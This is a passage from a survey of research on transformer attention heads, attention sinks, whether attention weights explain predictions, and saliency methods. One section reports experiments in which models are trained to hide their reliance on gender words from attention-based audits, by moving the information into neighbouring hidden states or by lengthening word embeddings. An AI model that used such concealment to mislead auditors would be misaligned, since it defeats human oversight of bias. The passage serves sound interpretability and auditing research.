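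To find out which heads the model needs, they multiplied the output of each head *i* by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0).$$

A larger λ closes more gates, and each closed gate removes a head. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. That model was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. A model trained on the subtitles needed only four encoder heads to stay within 0.25 points of its full score. Heads with identified functions survived longest, and when 17 heads were left, they still covered all of those functions.

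Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without any further training. In a large English–French translation model, they set the output of one encoder head at a time to zero. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed BLEU significantly, and 4 of those improved it. They could also reduce most layers to a single head with little loss, both in this model and in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the output to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

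To remove heads from all layers together, they ranked them by how sensitive the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ is to a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies the head's output and is normally 1:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. Voita and colleagues reached 79%, but in a different experiment. They let the encoder adapt as it lost heads, and they counted only the encoder's heads. Michel and colleagues also removed the heads that connect the output to the source, whose removal both teams found most harmful.

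### What redundancy means for interpreting a head

Suppose two heads both pass the subject's number to the verb. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still passes it, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Michel and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since most heads can be removed individually but not all at once. A harmless removal therefore shows that the model can do without the head while the others remain, but not that the head does nothing.

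A head can have a recognisable attention pattern without being important. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in BERT that tended to link words in the same semantic frame, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". They disabled heads by making them give equal weight to every token. Disabling either of the two did not lower accuracy on any of their tasks. Disabling some other heads improved results by up to 1.2 points, and disabling the whole first layer improved them by 3.2 points on one task. That task has a small dataset, so chance may account for part of the gain.

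Voita and colleagues found that specialized heads matter most, whereas *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports almost no correlation (0.015) between whether a head survives repeated pruning of BERT and whether it has a heterogeneous pattern. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many of Voita and colleagues' most important heads were positional, which Kovaleva and colleagues' scheme would class as diagonal. The BERT study also found diagonal patterns among its important heads. Both results suggest that heads that track neighbouring words are useful, and that a head's usefulness is a poor sign of linguistic sophistication.

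A head's function can also change. As Voita and colleagues removed heads, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites later evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads. So it is safer to say that head 10 in layer 8 usually links objects to verbs than to call it the part of BERT that handles objects. Researchers have continued to look for specialized heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studies heads that help a model continue repeated sequences, and it cites the studies by Clark, Voita and Htut.

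### A large weight on a short vector

Even for a single head, the weight is only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position *j* after the head has multiplied it by its value and output matrices. A token's contribution is the product of its weight and this vector, so they measure the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Here is an invented example for the word "barks":

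| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.048, 0.064) | 0.08 |
| dog | 0.15 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.75 |
| the | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 |

The separator has 80% of the attention weight but contributes about a tenth as much as "dog". Actual vector lengths usually vary less than in this example, typically by about 22% around a head's average, but in BERT-base's most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

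The separator tends to receive the largest weights when its vectors are shortest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's large share of attention mostly disappears when attention is measured by contribution instead of weight. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, though their weights were not systematically smaller.

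Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for the no-op account. It also explains the result of the earlier test with small changes. When the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ changes, the output changes in proportion to $f(x_j)$, so if that vector is short, the effect on BERT's error will usually be small. The two findings are therefore closely related and are not independent evidence.

Measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector has limits, because length ignores direction. If two tokens have equal attention weights and the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both appear to contribute, but their vectors cancel out when added.

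Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If "a" and "the" have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proposed "effective attention", which discards the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) applied it to BERT and found fewer vertical patterns and more block patterns than in the raw weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the problem is smaller than Brunner and colleagues thought, because the limited size of the key vectors restricts which weights a head can produce.

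### Tracing attention back to the words

In the higher layers, each position holds a mixture of words, so an attention weight on the position of "cabinet" also reflects attention to other words. Brunner and colleagues found that a token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks with every layer, though it usually remains the largest single contribution. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) compared the five attention patterns with the contributions of the input words and found that the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, while the block pattern remained visible in the first four layers.

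Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix *W*. To account for the residual connection, they mix in the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a position passing information to itself:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of *A* as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the proportions along each path from a word to a higher position and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices layer by layer:

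$$\tilde{A}_1 = A_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}.$$

Attention flow treats the entries as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between a word and a higher position.

Take "keys", "cabinet" and a gap for the verb. Suppose that in layer 1 "cabinet" gives all its weight to "keys", while the other two give theirs to themselves. In layer 2 the gap gives all its weight to "cabinet". These are the results for the gap after layer 2:

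| Source | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| cabinet | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| gap | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Someone who read only the layer 2 weights would think the verb depends on the attractor. Rollout gives "keys" and "cabinet" equal shares. The flow values are computed separately for each source and need not add to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with a symbol for unknown words and measuring the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for attention rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. Raw weights in the first layer, where positions still hold individual words, had a correlation of 0.69.

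Rollout and flow helped much less with a pretrained model. With the gradient of the output as the measure of importance, the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 on a compressed BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 on the small model. Rollout and flow also ignore the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the transformed vectors, so a large weight on the separator still counts in full. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the hidden states develop. Flow also requires a lot of computation, about 16 times as much when the length of the text doubles. *AtMan* (2023) describes it as impractical for large language models.

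### Attention sinks

Later models show much the same behaviour on a larger scale. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token in models that predict text from left to right, and the separator in most layers of BERT-base. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues measured a 15-billion-parameter model that gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token.

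The usual explanation, which generalizes the no-op account, is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so some tokens get weight even when none are relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) tests a variant that adds 1 to the denominator, which allows the total to fall below 1. If three tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, and the variant gives each 0.04. In the paper's simplified model, the variant reduced idle heads' attention to irrelevant tokens.

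The sink's position has different causes in left-to-right models and in BERT. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that in a left-to-right model every later token can attend to the first one, which receives nothing from the others. BERT has no such restriction. Clark and colleagues suggested that it might favour the separator because the separator is present in every input and never masked.

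Later work also shows that a sink can be essential even if it contributes little to the output. Left-to-right models fail when engineers delete the first few tokens from memory to save space. If a sink holds 0.9 of a head's weight, deleting it makes the remaining weights ten times as large, because they must still add up to 1. Clark and colleagues' test measured the effect of small changes to individual weights, so it could not have detected this rescaling. "No-op" fairly describes what the separator adds, but the separator also keeps other tokens' contributions small.

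Some papers suggest that sinks do contribute information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which many tokens attend to a separator and receive the same vector from it, which marks them as a group for the next layer. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the sink holds information about the whole input in models that process images and text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving heads a dedicated sink, which absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The two-layer model relies on a very large vector from the separator, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found small ones in BERT. A small vector could still mark a group of tokens if later layers were sensitive to its direction, and measuring its length cannot rule this out.

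## Are attention weights explanations?

Clark and colleagues used attention weights to describe what a head usually does across many sentences. Many researchers have also used them to explain individual predictions, colouring each word by its weight and offering the darkest words as the reason for the model's output. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that checked an occupation classifier for gender bias by reading its weights on words like "she".

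*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued against treating attention weights as explanations, although Wallace had previously presented attention as a source of interpretability. In one example, a classifier gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The word "waste" received a large attention weight, which suggests that it was responsible for the prediction. But when Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mostly "was", the probability stayed at 0.01.

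The dispute that followed was mostly about a simpler model than BERT. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) processes the text in both directions and computes a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer assigns each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$ and averages them, and a linear layer with weights θ turns the average into a prediction. Since that last step is linear, the calculation for a yes-or-no task can be rearranged:

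$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t,$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. The model is averaging word scores $s_t$. The attention weight determines how much a word's score counts, but it doesn't reveal whether the score is large or small, or even whether it is positive or negative.

### Two things an explanation should do

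Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stayed the same, the alternative weights would explain it equally well.

To test for agreement, they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%, ignoring ties.

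These are average correlations with attention. For the classification tasks, they cover one of the two classes (negative reviews, posts about baseball and patients without diabetes):

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
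| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a model without an LSTM, in which each hidden state depends on a single word. Attention agrees with the gradient much better in that model. In the BiLSTM, as in BERT's higher layers, the hidden state at "waste" also depends on other words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on them.

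Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is arbitrary, and this noise lowers τ. Jain and Wallace replied that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but on most datasets those two measures correlated considerably better with each other than either did with attention. They conceded that attention might still match the other measures on the few most important words.

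### Moving the weights without moving the prediction

Jain and Wallace first tested whether different weights change the prediction by shuffling each text's weights 100 times and recording the median change in the output. This change was often small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. In the review with "waste", it was 0.006.

They then searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that would change the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most about 0.69. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

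The formula for the model shows how this can happen. Take a text of two words, and swap weights of (0.9, 0.1) for (0.1, 0.9), a divergence of 0.37. The table gives the average score and the resulting probability for three invented pairs of word scores:

| Word scores | Weights (0.9, 0.1) | Weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.99, probability 0.73 | 0.91, probability 0.71 |
| 5.0 and 4.5 | 4.95, probability 0.993 | 4.55, probability 0.990 |
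| 5.0 and −1.0 | 4.40, probability 0.988 | −0.40, probability 0.401 |

When the two words have similar scores, nearly all the weight can move from one to the other with little effect on the prediction. The change in the first row is still slightly above the limit of 0.01. The change in the second row is well below it, because σ is almost flat for confident predictions. The weights determine the outcome only in the third row, where the scores conflict.

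BiLSTMs tend to produce similar hidden states throughout a text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes how Mohankumar and colleagues noticed this similarity and added a training objective to reduce it. Removing heavily weighted positions then changed the model's decisions more easily. The diabetes task is consistent with this. Adversarial weights were hard to find for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because only a few words in the record strongly indicate the disease.

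### Removing the most attended items

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the rest of the model, however those states relate to words. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some models averaged over all the words of a text, and others first combined the words of each sentence and then averaged over sentences. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

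Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But with the recurrent models that average over sentences, there were more than 80% of texts in which neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because a text can repeat the same information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

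They therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, following different rankings. A good ranking should need few removals. One alternative to attention was to rank items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In the yes-or-no model above, this amounts to ranking them by word score. Here is an invented positive review:

| Word | Attention weight | Word score | Product |
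|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| superb | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| dull | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.50 |

The products add up to 0.15, so the prediction is positive. If we remove words in order of attention weight, we start with "film". The average after rescaling is then 0.20, and the prediction changes only after we also remove "superb". If we remove them in order of gradient, we start with "superb", and the average falls to −0.64, so the prediction changes after one removal.

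Serrano and Smith tested 16 models in which an encoder mixes information between words before the final attention layer. In every model, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision outnumbered, by at least 1.6 to 1, those where the attention ranking needed fewer. The attention ranking often did better than a random order, so the weights carry some information. But in recurrent models that average over all the words, the decision often did not change until most of a long text had been removed, and an explanation hundreds of words long is not very useful.

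The decision changed sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Both teams therefore found that attention weights are more informative when each position still represents one word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but made two objections to the adversarial weights.

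Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights are not free parameters, because a component trained with the rest of the network computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace had overridden this component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so it was unclear whether any single trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid even if it isn't the only one. If a review calls a film both dull and a waste of time, either phrase is a good reason to classify the review as negative. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this argument, but thought a model should highlight all the plausible explanations.

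Researchers can address the objection about free parameters experimentally, by training a complete adversarial model. Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what someone wants from the explanation, so an experiment can't settle that question.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on binary classification with a BiLSTM. They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones to check whether the model needs attention. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on whole film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Because weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much, they dropped the two news datasets from the later tests.

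Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to measure how much the weights vary between runs. The weights varied little on film-review sentences. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without the disease differed widely between runs, so it is less surprising that adversarial weights differ from the originals there. This variation does not make the weights better explanations, though, since a developer who retrains such a model may see different words highlighted for the same prediction.

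For their third test, they took the weights from the trained BiLSTM and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
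| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this result doesn't show which words influenced the BiLSTM's predictions. If someone marked the informative words in a review by hand, the marks would also help the simple network, without explaining anything the BiLSTM did.

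The last row uses weights from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model. For each text, they penalized differences between its prediction $\hat{y}_a$ and the original model's prediction $\hat{y}_b$, and rewarded differences between the attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

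TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no task is the difference in predicted probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On whole film reviews, the adversarial model's weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, near the maximum. Its predictions differed from the original model's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905.

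Jain and Wallace's method had found even more extreme weights, so it exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. But at least for some datasets, the objection about free parameters did not refute their central claim that a trained model can make almost the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this and said it should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in the weights.

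They found the simple network's results more encouraging. On both film-review datasets, it did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal ones. Ordinary training evidently gives more weight to informative words. Yet the adversarial BiLSTM classified the same reviews well while giving its weight to words that were little help to the simple network, so good predictions don't guarantee informative weights.

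The same training may not work on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to extend it to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another failed to produce different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that even when the training succeeds, one can't tell whether very different weights reflect a deceptive explanation or another good one without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

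### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi and colleagues avoided that problem by using tasks in which they knew that certain words improved accuracy. In one, a model has to decide from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers adjusted the data so that gender words such as "Ms." were a useful clue. They then trained models with a penalty on the total attention to a forbidden set of words *F*:

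$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in F} \alpha_t\Big).$$

The penalty is 0.69λ if half the attention goes to the forbidden words and 0.01λ if only 1% does. Unlike Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, the resulting weights come from the model itself.

The next table gives results for three tasks. In the second, the label is the gender of the pronouns in a biography. In the third, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and made every word of the review forbidden, so a model that ignored those words could only guess. All figures are percentages, and those for BERT average its attention over heads:

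| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Attention to the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| BiLSTM, gender of pronouns | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| BERT, surgeon or physician | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
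| BERT, film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

In most cases, attention to the forbidden words almost disappeared while accuracy stayed the same, so the models must still have used them. The BiLSTM on film reviews, however, lost 16 points of accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues suspected it was too small to learn both to do the task and to keep its attention off the forbidden words.

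They identified two ways models do this. A BiLSTM can copy information about "she" into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention to the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies. A model that applies attention directly to word embeddings cannot copy the information, so it made the embeddings of the forbidden words longer, and a tiny weight times a long vector still affected the output. When the researchers set those weights to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%. The vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT would help to reveal the second method, but not the first.

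Three graduate students then examined 50 predictions from each of three BiLSTMs on the surgeon-or-physician task, with words highlighted by attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of those from the model trained to hide its use of gender. They rated the second model's highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary model's, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. The third model, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, also hid the influence of gender, but its highlights scored only 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word.

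The experiment shows that a regulator can't rule out bias by checking the attention weights of a model whose developer wants to hide it. It doesn't show that attention weights are misleading in models that weren't trained to deceive, and three people are too few to estimate how often this kind of manipulation would fool auditors.

### Faithful or plausible?

Some of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, even if it isn't accurate.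 By that definition, a decision can have several explanations, so the adversarial weights don't show that the original weights aren't one of them.

The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation, because a convincing but unfaithful one may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with highlighted reasons.

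They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since they would already have to know how the model reached its decision.

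Jacovi and Goldberg found that most tests of faithfulness depend on one of three assumptions:

| Assumption | Test that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Training a second model with the same predictions but different attention |
| A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly | Looking for different explanations of the same decision |
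| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | Removing the highest-ranked words and checking whether the decision changes |

None of these assumptions is reliable. Two models can classify a review the same way using different words, so their attention weights could differ and still be faithful to each model. This weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model as evidence against attention. The third assumption fails when a text contains several words that are each enough to support the prediction, such as "superb" and "wonderful". Removing one may then have little effect, as with redundant attention heads.

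Since every explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always be able to find a counterexample. They favor measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. Attention might, for instance, be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They leave it to others to define such a measure.

### Saliency methods as the alternative

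Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use attention. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose, and they take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Researchers had already been using gradients to test attention, so Bastings and Filippova suggested using the gradients directly. Computing them takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

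The simplest saliency methods use the gradient of the output *f* with respect to a word's embedding $x_i$. Its length measures how sensitive the output is to the word. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding itself gives an estimate of what the word contributed:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input} = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i.$$

Suppose each word is a single number and the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The output is three times as sensitive to the first word, but the first word contributes only 0.3 and the second contributes 2.

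Gradients fail when the output has stopped responding. If the output is *x* up to a maximum of 1, and *x* is 2, the gradient is 0 even though the word produced the entire output. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline *b* to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big).$$

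With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

Occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, replaces one word's embedding with zeros and measures how much the output changes. Testing every word in a text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing its value among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words.

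Saliency methods also have problems, as Bastings and Filippova concede. Blanking out a word may change the output only because the input has become unfamiliar, as can happen when a property is erased from a vector. Some methods give unintuitive results or violate conditions that researchers consider reasonable. A single score for each word also can't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

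Different saliency methods can also disagree. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites two studies by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation between explanation methods, particularly in complex settings, and concluded that agreement between methods is not a test of quality unless the right answer is known. This undermines Jain and Wallace's correlation test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing, because disagreement between attention and gradients doesn't alone establish which is wrong. Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients were not the ground truth.

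The case for saliency therefore rests more on what the methods are designed to do than on evidence that they are accurate. Bastings and Filippova also make it only for a developer who wants to know which words a prediction depended on. They consider research into the role of attention heads, such as Voita and colleagues' work on translation, perfectly justified. They also mention an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

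### What is settled, and for which models

The evidence against using attention weights as explanations is clearest for recurrent models that classify a single text. Their attention weights do not reliably rank words by importance, and researchers can often change the weights drastically with little effect on the output. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the studies that followed the original exchange. Several confirmed the negative result with other methods. For example, Thorne and colleagues found that attention explained an LSTM's judgments about sentence pairs less well than LIME, which fits a linear model to the LSTM's predictions on many altered copies of a text.

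Other studies in the review explain how attention ends up on the wrong words. Bai and colleagues point out that if someone adds random tokens such as "A", "B" and "C" to every document, a model may learn to give some of them high weights even though they carry no information about the class. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs gave much of their attention to punctuation on several datasets.

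Attempts to make attention weights better explanations have had mixed results. Bibal and colleagues report that tying each hidden state more closely to its own word made attention more faithful. Concentrating the weights on fewer words makes them look easier to interpret, but it generally lowered their agreement with other measures.

Results from tasks with a single input text may not carry over to tasks that depend more on attention. Vashishth and colleagues found that with one input text, attention is little more than a gate that multiplies each hidden state. When a model has to relate two texts, as in translation, replacing the learned weights greatly reduces its performance. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, making the weights equal lowered the BLEU score for English–German translation from 24.4 to 18.5. But attention can be necessary without being the best explanation. Bastings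 and Filippova report that even in translation, saliency methods matched words with their translations more accurately than attention did.

Lopardo and colleagues studied a simplified transformer mathematically. It has one attention layer with *K* heads, followed by a linear layer, and its output for a text is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\, W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)},$$

where $v_t^{(i)}$ is the value vector of word *t* in head *i*, and $W^{(i)}$ is the part of the linear layer that belongs to that head. A map of average attention uses only the weights $\alpha_t^{(i)}$. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.6 in both of two heads, and that multiplying its value vectors by $W^{(i)}$ gives 2 in one head and −2 in the other. Its average attention is 0.6, but its contributions cancel out.

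Lopardo and colleagues derived exact formulas for the gradient and LIME explanations of this model, and both depend on parts of the model that attention maps leave out. In one of their examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods did. Every method highlighted "questionable", but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as counting against a positive verdict. Attention weights can't distinguish a reason for a decision from a reason against it because they are never negative. This model doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer, so mixing cannot be the whole problem with using attention weights as explanations.

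BERT is harder to analyze because a word can influence its output through many heads in several layers. In later models with strong attention sinks, an uncorrected heat map would mostly highlight the sink regardless of the text. Combining attention across layers may help. Bibal and colleagues cite a proof that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow method does produce Shapley values, at least within a layer. But these values divide up the flow of attention rather than the model's output, and Abnar and Zuidema found that flow agreed only weakly with gradients in a pretrained model.

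Bibal and colleagues consider attention more promising as a global explanation, which describes how a model generally works. They cite the heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects. Such a head can reliably track objects without explaining why BERT called a particular review negative. Bibal and colleagues also found few studies of attention as an explanation in models with several heads. A year later, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

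## Visualization and analysis toolkits

Comparing an attention map with a gradient for the same sentence requires code for both. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that adapting research code to a new model can take days. Several groups therefore packaged such methods into software from 2016 onwards. Some tools only display a model's internal numbers or estimate which words mattered for an output. Others also let the user change something and observe the effect, which gives stronger evidence about what the model uses.

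### Viewers of hidden states and attention

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a viewer for recurrent networks. The user loads a text and a trained network's hidden states for it, selects a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool finds the hidden-state components that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then searches the text for other phrases that share the most of these components. If the selected phrase has components 3, 17 and 42 above the threshold, a phrase with 3, 17 and 90 ranks above one with only 3, because it shares two components instead of one. The tool displays the 50 best matches with annotations such as parts of speech.

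In a language model trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases. This suggests that the network distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases, but Strobelt and colleagues note that the tool can't confirm or deny this. In a separate test, they compared the on-off patterns of all noun and verb phrases in an annotated corpus and found that the patterns separated the two groups.

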